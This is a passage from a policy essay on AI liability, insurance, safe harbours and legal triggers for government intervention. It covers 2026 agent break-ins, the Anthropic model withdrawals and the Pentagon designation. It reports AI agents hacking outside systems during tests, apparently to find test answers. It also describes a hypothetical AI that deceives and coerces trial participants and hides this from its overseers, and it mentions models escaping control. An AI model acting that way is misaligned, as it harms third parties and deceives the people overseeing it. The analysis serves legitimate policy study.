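Legislators could also increase the number of suits by letting someone other than the victim bring them. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a suit that the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology brought against OpenAI under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition. OpenAI is contesting it, and points out that it published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model. California generally requires a private plaintiff in an unfair-competition case to have lost money or property, which is hard for a campaign group to show. Legislators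 could relax that requirement, but this would also make it easier to bring weak cases.

### Two bills on AI agents

The main federal hacking law, the CFAA, requires intent, so it probably doesn't cover most of the 2026 break-ins. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them and that "no one could be liable under current law", according to The Next Web's *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear, Bloomberg says* (2026). Two proposals in Congress would close that gap in different ways, and a third is aimed at state legislatures.

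| Proposal | Who is liable | For what | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers | Hacking by their agents | Failure to use reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | Announced 1 October 2026, not passed by 9 November |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators, the people or businesses that run an agent | Hacking damage or loss | Knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes it | Same |
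| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm caused by their agents | Strict liability | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Frontier labs | Catastrophic harm caused by their models | Strict liability | Published July 2026 for states to adopt |

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk reports that developers would face both civil and criminal liability, and that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop an offence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that when Hawley previewed the bill in September, he spoke of companies that design agents recklessly. Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so it is harder to prove than a failure to use reasonable safeguards. The announced bill therefore seems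 stricter on developers than his preview.

OpenAI would have had trouble denying that it knew its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability in July. The dispute would have been about whether its safeguards were reasonable given the earlier warnings.

The bill would do less to increase what a victim can recover. Under the CFAA, a civil plaintiff can claim the cost of investigating an intrusion and repairing the damage, and revenue lost because a service was interrupted. The hosting company in the earlier example could claim its $400,000 in repairs, but probably not the $2 million in sales it lost when nervous customers left. Unless the bill also lets victims claim more kinds of loss, their claims will remain small compared with the cost of pausing an important test.

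The powers to stop a test and to prosecute could matter more. A court order that halts a lab's testing for a month may cost it far more than $400,000, and an attorney general doesn't have to wait for a victim with a large loss. Criminal charges can also deter a manager who expects to leave before any damages are due. Murphy says the bill would force the heads of AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison. But prison would be a harsh penalty for merely failing to take reasonable safeguards, and prosecutors who thought so might rarely bring charges.

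Lori Trahan, a Democrat on the House committee that handles technology, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (Targeted News Service, *Trahan Unveils CLAIM Act Discussion Draft to Hold AI Developers Accountable*, 2026). The draft would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to The Next Web, and would make it easier for outsiders to sue (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). It goes further than the Hawley–Murphy bill because victims would not have to argue about which safeguards a careful lab would use.

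Neither proposal is law, and both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote its model bill so that victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. In its summary, the institute argues that outsiders cannot prove carelessness when only the labs have access to the evidence. That is a good reason for strict liability, but it would have the least effect on the largest disasters because it does not increase what a lab can pay.

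The group also objects that labs use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that cannot test or repair the models. Dickinson Wright notes that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An outsider can still sue the lab, but the lab may then be able to recover the money from its customer. Whether that weakens deterrence depends on who could have prevented the harm. An airline can decide which accounts its agent may use, but it can't retrain the model. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, who says the law has not settled how far users share responsibility for what they tell a model to do. A statute that allocates responsibility would therefore help even if it did not increase total damages.

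### Weil's proposal for near misses

The most ambitious plan to repair liability would make labs pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Weil (2024) explains in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that ordinary damages cannot deter a disaster so large that it would bankrupt the company or stop the courts from working. He would combine strict liability for ordinary harm with punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a lab risked something far worse.

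In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

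The $2 billion award makes the lab bear the whole risk only if every use of such a system leads to an accident and a successful suit. If only one use in four did, the lab's expected punitive payment would be $500 million, and the court would have to award $8 billion for the expected payment to equal the expected harm. Weil's idea therefore needs the same kind of multiplier as ordinary damages.

His plan can be applied to the lab that had a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, of which victims could collect only $100 billion. The expected harm was $1 billion a year, but the lab expected to pay only $100 million, so it rejected a $300 million precaution that would have removed the danger. Suppose the same weakness also causes a small accident once every five years on average, and the victims always sue and win. An award of $4.5 billion after each accident would add $900 million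 a year to the lab's expected payments, making them equal to the expected harm from the large accident. An award of just over $1 billion would be enough to make the lab take the $300 million precaution.

The required award grows as small accidents become rarer. If one happened every 50 years on average, the award would have to be $45 billion. If one happened every 100 years and half the lawsuits failed, the award would have to be $180 billion, which is more than the lab has.

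### Whether juries could set the award

Critics doubt that a court can estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. If one expert puts it at 0.2% and another at 0.002%, the award in the clinical-trial case is either $2 billion or $20 million. Weil accepts that this is a formidable problem and has urged researchers to work on it, but he replies that any policy to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody states it. Jurors would also know more than a regulator writing a rule in advance, because they would have seen how the system failed.

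The reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator can often act on a much rougher estimate. The $300 million precaution is worth taking if the yearly chance of the $1 trillion disaster is above 0.03%. An official only has to decide whether the chance is above that figure, whereas a jury has to estimate the chance itself, and any error changes the award in proportion. Weil's point about timing is stronger, because investigators may learn from the logs of a real failure something nobody could have known when writing the rule, for example that an agent recognised a real target and carried on.

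American law on punitive damages is another obstacle. As Weil notes, courts normally require malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensatory damages. In his example the ratio is 200 to 1. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil has some support from a 1993 case, in which the Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in 2007 it held that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case, which would include most victims of an imagined catastrophe.

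A state legislature could remove the requirement of malice, but not the constitutional limits. It might instead make the payment a penalty owed to the state, though that would depend on an official willing to bring the case.

### Disasters without a warning

Weil's plan also depends on accidents that reveal the larger danger. He accepts that the threat of punitive damages may not deter labs if they and their insurers are confident that no such accident will happen. He sees no strong reason to expect this, but allows that it might justify other policies. Some dangers seem likely to come with little warning. For example, a model might help someone make a biological weapon without causing a smaller accident first.

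A lab might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a $50 million filter would do this in the earlier example. A lab that expected to pay $900 million a year for small accidents would buy the filter. It would then have little reason to spend $300 million on the precaution that protects the public, because its remaining exposure would be only $100 million. Weil would reduce this problem by having the court estimate how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk, and linking the award to that estimate. The court would then have to make a second difficult estimate.

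Even when there is a warning, it may not give anyone grounds to sue. An AI agent that gains full control of a hospital's network and then stops has revealed a serious danger, but the hospital may have lost only a few hours of staff time. A plan that relies on damages needs a victim with a valid claim, whereas outside inspectors could investigate without one.

Weil wrote partly in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mainly fill gaps until proper regulation exists. They worry that strict liability could hinder innovation and that courts adapt too slowly. Weil answers that labs would give up only activities whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. He wants legislatures to set the rules in advance, since labs respond to the payments they expect as well as to past judgments. His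 answer on innovation assumes that awards are roughly accurate, because labs would abandon some valuable work if juries overestimated the risk tenfold.

He accepts that liability works poorly against election disinformation, foreign labs and attacks by hostile states. It also cannot cover harm that comes through competition. If one lab publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and a second lab then cuts its safety work to stay ahead, no court would make the first lab pay for the second lab's accident.

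### Making labs pay for one another's disasters

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) describes another way to deal with a lab that can't pay. Under shared residual liability, if one lab caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, its competitors would cover the remaining damages. Each would pay according to how risky it was, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American states already do something similar with funds that make insurers cover the claims of an insurer that fails.

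Suppose five labs each have the 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and $100 billion that victims could collect. The victims of one disaster could now collect $500 billion instead of $100 billion. The lab that caused it would still lose only its own $100 billion, so it would still reject the $300 million precaution if it considered only its own losses. But the other four would together save $400 million a year in expected payments if it took the precaution, so they would have reason to pressure it or help it pay.

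Friedman thinks the labs might share safety tools and agree on common practices and outside audits. He also expects them to act faster than officials because they understand the technology. These benefits are plausible but depend on close cooperation between competitors. He suggests that the law include an antitrust exemption to remove doubt. Hawley rejected such an exemption for the labs at the September hearing, so the plan could have trouble in Congress.

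Spreading the cost might also make labs less careful. Friedman's simplest answer is for competitors to pay nothing until the responsible lab has spent all it has. He admits that this could backfire if that lab was unusually well placed to prevent future harm, perhaps because it was close to a safety breakthrough. He suggests alternatives, such as a fixed sum above which competitors would start to pay. The competitors might treat the money as a loan.

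His way of dividing the bill has a weakness that he does not fully answer. Computing power, model size and revenue measure a lab's size more directly than its care. A large lab with excellent controls could owe more than a small, careless one, and improving those controls further would not reduce its share. To reward better controls, the formula would need to include test results or audit findings, and someone would have to check those.

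Friedman also recognises that the scheme does nothing if courts rarely hold the first lab liable. The scheme only increases the assets that victims can reach, so it works best with strict liability.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could give labs an immediate reason to change dangerous practices. A lab might not owe damages for ten years, but it has to pay its premium this year, and an insurer can charge more if the lab's practices are dangerous. Weil would require labs to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous abilities increase. A lab could not release a model unless it found coverage it could afford or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. An insurer may also judge the danger more soberly than a confident founder would.

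Insurance can also make a company less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Insurers can inspect a lab's systems, require certain precautions as a condition of cover, refuse to pay if the lab breaks the terms, and leave the lab to pay the first part of each loss. They can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But Trout cites cases in which insurers charged too little to win customers, or encouraged them to comply superficially and hide information.

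Whether insurers help depends on who buys the policy, what risk it covers, who the insurer is and how much competition it faces. Trout expects insurance to help most when it covers catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the lab's customers. It adds less when customers are the ones hurt, because they already put some pressure on the company.

Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate. A few large developers would have to insure against catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a mutual, a single specialised insurer that they own together. The mutual would have no rivals, so it would not need to cut prices to win business, and it could compare incidents across the labs. A lab could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else, because the money would stay inside the same company. He thinks a broad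 requirement to buy shallow cover from any insurer would work less well.

The size of the policy limits how much the premium can encourage a lab to take precautions. If the law required $20 billion of cover against the 0.1% risk, a fair premium would be about $20 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk would save the lab that $20 million, far less than the $300 million it cost. An insurer could have more influence by refusing to cover a lab without the precaution, but that decision would be much like a regulator's.

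The United States has such a system for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance and must all contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds it. Together these sources provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the operators' liability above that. Weil opposes copying the limit for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe, so labs should continue to bear the cost of the worst outcomes.

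In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use the discouraging experience with cyber insurance to argue against expecting too much from liability and insurance for AI. Insurers need data on which precautions work, but companies that have suffered a breach often withhold the details for fear of lawsuits. The same problem would probably affect AI, although a single insurer covering all the main labs could demand their incident records.

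### What insurers cover and exclude

Some insurers have been moving to exclude AI risks, while others have been moving to cover them. In January 2026 the data company Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plan to do so.

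Others have begun to sell cover. Since 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London have backed policies from the company Armilla that pay out when an AI tool performs badly. Trout's employer insures companies against the failures of AI agents. These policies mainly suit businesses that sell or use AI, whose losses are easier to estimate than a frontier lab's.

The labs seem to have little insurance against the largest risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of a $1 trillion disaster. The gap supports Trout's view that a suitable insurer for catastrophic AI risk is unlikely to appear unless governments intervene in the market.

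### Protection in exchange for precautions

Some reformers would offer labs a safe harbour, which reduces their liability if they take agreed precautions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as an incentive for companies to accept outside audits and disclose what they do.

The best argument for specifying which measures protect a lab from lawsuits is that the threat of being sued can discourage useful behaviour. A lab that reviews dangerous conversations creates evidence that plaintiffs can use, as OpenAI may find in the Tumbler Ridge cases. Labs might also spend money on precautions that look good in court but protect nobody, as some military doctors apparently did by giving extra treatment. If a lab knew exactly which measures would protect it, it could adopt them and search its records more openly.

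Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, developed this idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and supervise private bodies that certify labs. Labs could choose whether to take part, and certified labs would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Private bodies might hire experts and update their standards faster than an agency could. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that Virginia has directed officials to study whether independent certifiers of this kind are feasible.

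Because the protection is limited to customer misuse, a certified lab might escape the Florida State claims but would still be liable if its own agent broke into the hosting company during a test. Other cases, such as *Raine*, would depend on what counts as misuse. Certifiers could compete for the labs' business by being lenient, so the scheme's effectiveness would depend on how well the government supervised them.

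Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a narrower bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, in June 2025. It would protect a developer from liability when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used its AI to serve a client and made a mistake. The developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails, and would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. This makes some sense because a doctor can check an answer before acting on it and a patient can still sue the doctor. The Act would not affect most of the 2026 failures. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state bills would protect companies that follow risk-management guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

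The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed in spring 2026, SB 3444, would shield a frontier lab from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The lab would have to publish safety and transparency reports, and would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI presented the bill as a step towards consistent national rules.

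Bessent's general objection to liability exemptions applies strongly here, because a lab with this protection would pay nothing for a disaster caused by mere carelessness. The shield would weaken deterrence most for harms between $1 billion and about $100 billion, which a large lab could pay for in full. It would change little for a $1 trillion harm, since the lab could pay only a small part of that anyway. In return, the public would get reports, which a lab can publish without making its models safer. The administration has not been entirely consistent on this point, since it has advised agencies to limit liability for labs that report incidents.

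Labs that face weak liability have little reason to accept a safe harbour with demanding conditions. The lab in the first example expects to pay only $10 million in today's money, so it would not spend $60 million on the precaution to gain immunity. If reforms increased its expected payment to $72 million, the offer would be worth taking, but the lab would then have reason to take the precaution anyway. An optional safe harbour therefore cannot do much to replace weak liability. It is more useful where liability is already strong and labs are unsure which precautions courts will accept.

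### When repair is enough

A legislator can rely on better liability rules alone if the reformed law meets four conditions for the failure in question:

1. Victims will usually learn what happened and which lab was responsible.
2. They can recover most of their loss without proving that anyone intended it.
3. The worst realistic harm, with any multiplier, is smaller than the assets and insurance they could collect from.
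4. The expected payment, reduced for delay, exceeds the full cost of the precaution to the lab, including business lost to competitors.

Harm to chatbot users comes close to meeting the conditions under which liability deters harm. When a user dies, the family usually knows which chatbot was involved, and the large labs can pay damages. The remaining obstacles are disputes over whether a chatbot is legally a product and what caused the death. Courts or legislatures could remove much of the legal uncertainty without creating a new agency.

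Break-ins by agents do not meet the first two conditions under current American law. A duty to notify victims, strict liability and larger fixed damages could make it feasible to sue over the smaller cases. The fourth condition would still be hard to meet when a pause in testing costs a lab hundreds of millions of dollars in lost business, because damages high enough to outweigh that loss could be far out of proportion to the harm. If all the labs had to follow the same rule, each would lose much less business to competitors by pausing.

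Catastrophes fail the third condition under every proposal. Even five labs together could pay only half of a $1 trillion loss, and Weil's near-miss damages depend on warning incidents that may never happen. An economic model by Chen and co-authors suggests that liability above the actual harm can help with ordinary losses, while regulation can do better for extreme risks. Legislators should still strengthen liability for extreme risks, since it makes labs look for dangers that officials have missed, but they should add other controls without waiting to see whether it works.

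## Defining what triggers government intervention

A legislature that adds controls to liability must also decide when officials may use them. It could leave the decision to their judgment, or it could write into law a trigger, a fixed condition that permits or requires them to act. For the bakery with the delivery vans, the law might let an inspector visit after one brake failure and require the inspector to take the fleet off the road after three in a year.

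If officials are allowed but not required to intervene, they can still overlook the failures of a company they like. A requirement to intervene, however, will sometimes force them to punish a company that has already solved the problem. One compromise is to make them either act or publish their reasons for not acting.

### The case for fixing the conditions in advance

A lab that knows what triggers intervention can plan to avoid it. If the law penalises any lab that waits more than a week to tell a victim about a break-in, the lab can hire people to meet that deadline. Known triggers can also deter failures that lawsuits currently don't. In the earlier example, a month's delay to a new model cost a lab $200 million. If a failure brought a 50% chance of a compulsory one-month pause, the lab would expect to lose $100 million, so the $60 million precaution would be worth buying.

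Fixed conditions for intervention also make it harder for officials to punish enemies or spare friends, because anyone can compare how they treated two labs with the same record. They make decisions easier for courts to review, because a judge can decide whether a lab missed a deadline much more easily than whether it was dangerous. Once a lab has met a published condition, an official who does not intervene has to explain why.

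### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's staff, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

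The department acted after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the letter gave no details of the danger, that the software flaws found in the demonstration were minor, and that rival models could find them too. The administration blamed Anthropic, and a senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said that Anthropic's response to the problem had destroyed trust.

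Two weeks later the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. It then withdrew the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. It negotiated these terms privately, so they gave other labs little guidance.

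Published conditions would have helped Anthropic plan. It spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others, and still did not know what sort of weakness would lead to a withdrawal. Published conditions would also have helped outsiders judge whether Commerce was being fair. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that nobody explained why the order covered only Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and that some people suspected the government of targeting the company. There is no proof that it did. But according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review.

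The legal basis was doubtful too. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Commerce had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely is not exporting it, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the controls lasted less than three weeks, and courts rarely settle a new legal question that quickly.

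The episode also partly supports the case for discretion. If Fable 5 had been as dangerous as the officials feared, an order that took effect in hours would have done far more good than harm. Discretion did not lead to consistent action, though. The following month, OpenAI's agents actually broke into another company, Hugging Face, yet no comparable order to OpenAI has come to light.

### A voluntary order that works like a licence

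Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order on testing AI models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to build a classified test of hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Labs could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for new models.

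In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government's steps add up to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in June. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, which its chief executive called bad news. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Conner argues that a lab will treat a request as an order once it has seen what happened to a competitor.

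Applicants for a licence can normally read its requirements, but the administration finished its framework in August and kept it secret. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a lab must do to win approval. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the consultant Michelle De Mooy (2026) writes that no one had published the criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that had early access to restricted models.

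OpenAI could have refused the request, and Just Security points out that a president cannot lawfully create a permit system without a statute. Conner's description is therefore more accurate about how labs behave than about the law. The lack of a legal basis makes the arrangement worse for a lab in one respect, because there is no formal decision to appeal. A lab planning a release that summer had no settled rule to follow, and Crowell & Moring note that the administration changed direction again in September and endorsed self-policing.

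Conner accepts that the June action may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's action against Anthropic rested on a statute with conditions. In February 2026 the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company estimates its losses at billions of dollars.

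One of the laws, from 2018, appears to set a careful trigger. The head of an agency must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The supplier has a right to notice, a chance to reply, and review by the court. The court found that Anthropic had received prompt notice. According to Anthropic's (2026) court brief, the written decision was dated 3 March but reached the company on 19 March.

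These safeguards did not settle what the law covered. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that somebody may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design to disrupt its use. In September, two of the three judges held that this covers a company that builds restrictions into its model. They saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant because the definition depends on what a supplier does, not why, as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

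In August, Judge Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, had reached the opposite result on the designation under the other law. She found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it, and she also blocked a government-wide ban on the company. Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws and different orders, and the appeals judges wrote that they did not disagree with her conclusions. The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own work, while other agencies may still use it.

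Setting a condition in advance is therefore not enough if its wording is loose. "Otherwise manipulate" was broad enough to be used against a company for keeping a safety restriction, nearly the opposite of what a trigger for safety failures should do. Courts may also be reluctant to correct mistakes quickly when officials invoke national security. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk. A trigger for labs should name the conduct precisely, such as entering an outsider's computer system without permission, so that courts have less to interpret.

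### Why fixed lines fail, and what can be done about it

AI laws most often set their threshold by the amount of computing used to train a model, which a lab can measure and knows before training ends. But De Mooy calls this a screen rather than a definition of risk, because labs find ways to get the same ability from less computing, and later adjustments can add dangerous abilities without crossing the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier.

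Review dates are the usual proposal for keeping thresholds up to date as the technology changes. The FRONTIER Act appears to let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes a power to increase the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. If training keeps getting more efficient, officials will need to lower the computing threshold, and review dates will be of little use if the law doesn't allow that.

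Companies also adjust their conduct to stay just within legal limits. A lab could split a training run into smaller ones, or take 29 days to notify a victim if the limit were 30. De Mooy proposes combining several indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, checks for changes made after training, the number of users and incident reports. Five measures are harder to manipulate than one. But a lab may then be unable to tell whether it is close to triggering intervention, and giving labs that certainty was the main reason for fixing conditions in advance. A rule that triggers intervention when any two of three conditions are met keeps most of the certainty.

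A more serious problem is that a trigger that waits for two smaller failures does nothing if a lab's first failure is a catastrophe. Officials therefore need a reserve power for emergencies, and the argument is over how to prevent a repeat of June. The Atlantic Council's article would require a written finding, notice to congressional committees within 48 hours and expiry after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. These limits are sensible, but the article would also require the finding to show "broad, ongoing harm", so officials could not act on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. The FRONTIER Act covers impending risks as well as present ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers over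 systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

The James Madison Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, objects to any such power, arguing that a regulatory choke point will inevitably become a political tool for a later administration. The Anthropic cases make that fear reasonable. But the administration used existing laws in both cases, so refusing to pass a new one would not remove the danger. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) suggests tightening export-control law so that officials can't use it arbitrarily against one company. A new emergency power would need to be paired with that change, or officials could use whichever law had fewer safeguards.

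### Four things a trigger could measure

| Trigger | Example | When the state can act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model passes a set score in a hacking test | Before any harm | Applies to careful and careless labs alike |
| Harm done | Failures cause $10 million of damage in a year | After the harm | Ignores near misses |
| Conduct | A lab notifies a victim late, or a failure recurs after a claimed fix | After a failure, possibly a minor one | Most of the evidence is in the lab's own logs |
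| Penalties that no longer work | A lab repeats a failure after paying for it | Often years later | No use where nobody has paid anything |

A capability trigger is the only one of the four that reliably comes before harm. Just Security considers the government's planned hacking test a sound basis for mandatory review. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the hardest part of the June order will be deciding which models it covers. Even a perfect test would not identify labs that fail repeatedly, because every frontier lab will eventually build a model that meets its threshold. Capability is therefore a good reason to impose the same duties on all frontier labs rather than single one out.

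Harm is the easiest trigger to prove, and a company has little basis for objecting when the state responds to damage the company caused. But a harm trigger would not have covered most of the 2026 break-ins, which did little measurable damage.

A lab's conduct is the best guide to whether it needs supervision, since the lab controls it, but evidence of that conduct is hard to get. The Atlantic Council's article warns that companies may stop sharing information if it can lead to enforcement, and argues that thresholds should not depend on what they volunteer. A legislature can reduce the problem by penalizing concealment much more heavily than disclosure. For instance, a failure that officials discover might count three times as much toward the threshold as one the lab reports within a week. Labs would still have some reason not to look for failures, so officials would need a right to inspect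 their logs.

The last kind of trigger fits the argument about liability most closely. If a lab pays damages and then repeats the failure, the penalty was too small or came too late, as Meta's breach of its 2012 privacy order suggests. But applied to individual labs, this trigger would not have allowed intervention against any of them in 2026, because no court had yet made one pay for a break-in. The test makes more sense when applied to the whole class of harm. A legislature could provide that if fewer than one in ten known break-ins leads to a payment within two years, the law will treat lawsuits as failing to deter them and the conduct triggers will take effect.

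### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own bill. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, outside evaluators would examine each lab and report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and immediate danger of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

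The threshold would exclude many harms. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government could not block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that helped criminals commit fraud. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the disclosed incidents had caused harm on the required scale.

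The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the Hugging Face break-in would not have triggered any of the bill's provisions. He is probably right about a suspension. Suspension depends on risk rather than damage already done, so the Commerce Department could have argued that agents with administrator-level access might have caused a disaster. But OpenAI would have replied that the agents were looking for test answers, and a judge would have been unlikely to find an imminent $1 billion risk in that. His claim is weaker on reporting, because Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, says the draft requires labs to report when a model breaks containment and reaches outside systems.

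The procedure for intervening matters as much as the threshold. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's bill use almost the same figures, which they share with California's law, but the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce act before a court rules. Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days or, after a full written finding, a final order lasting up to 90 days, which it could renew only with a new finding. The lab could demand a quick hearing at which Commerce would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Under Anthropic's bill, the model stays in use until a judge decides. The advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's earlier post, *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that this bill would require Commerce to show that no alternative would prevent the harm, and the court to consider the harm to the developer.

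A hypothetical case shows when the government should wait for a judge before suspending a model. Suppose a ruling takes five days, and a model that really is dangerous has a 2% chance each day of causing $1 billion of harm. Waiting then has an expected cost of nearly $100 million. If suspension costs $10 million a day, suspending the model during those five days costs $50 million. Suspending it immediately is better only if more than about half of such alarms are correct. If the possible harm is $100 billion, immediate suspension is better even if 99 alarms in 100 are false. The argument for going to a judge first is therefore reasonable for harms near the bill's threshold, but very weak for the disasters Anthropic warns about.

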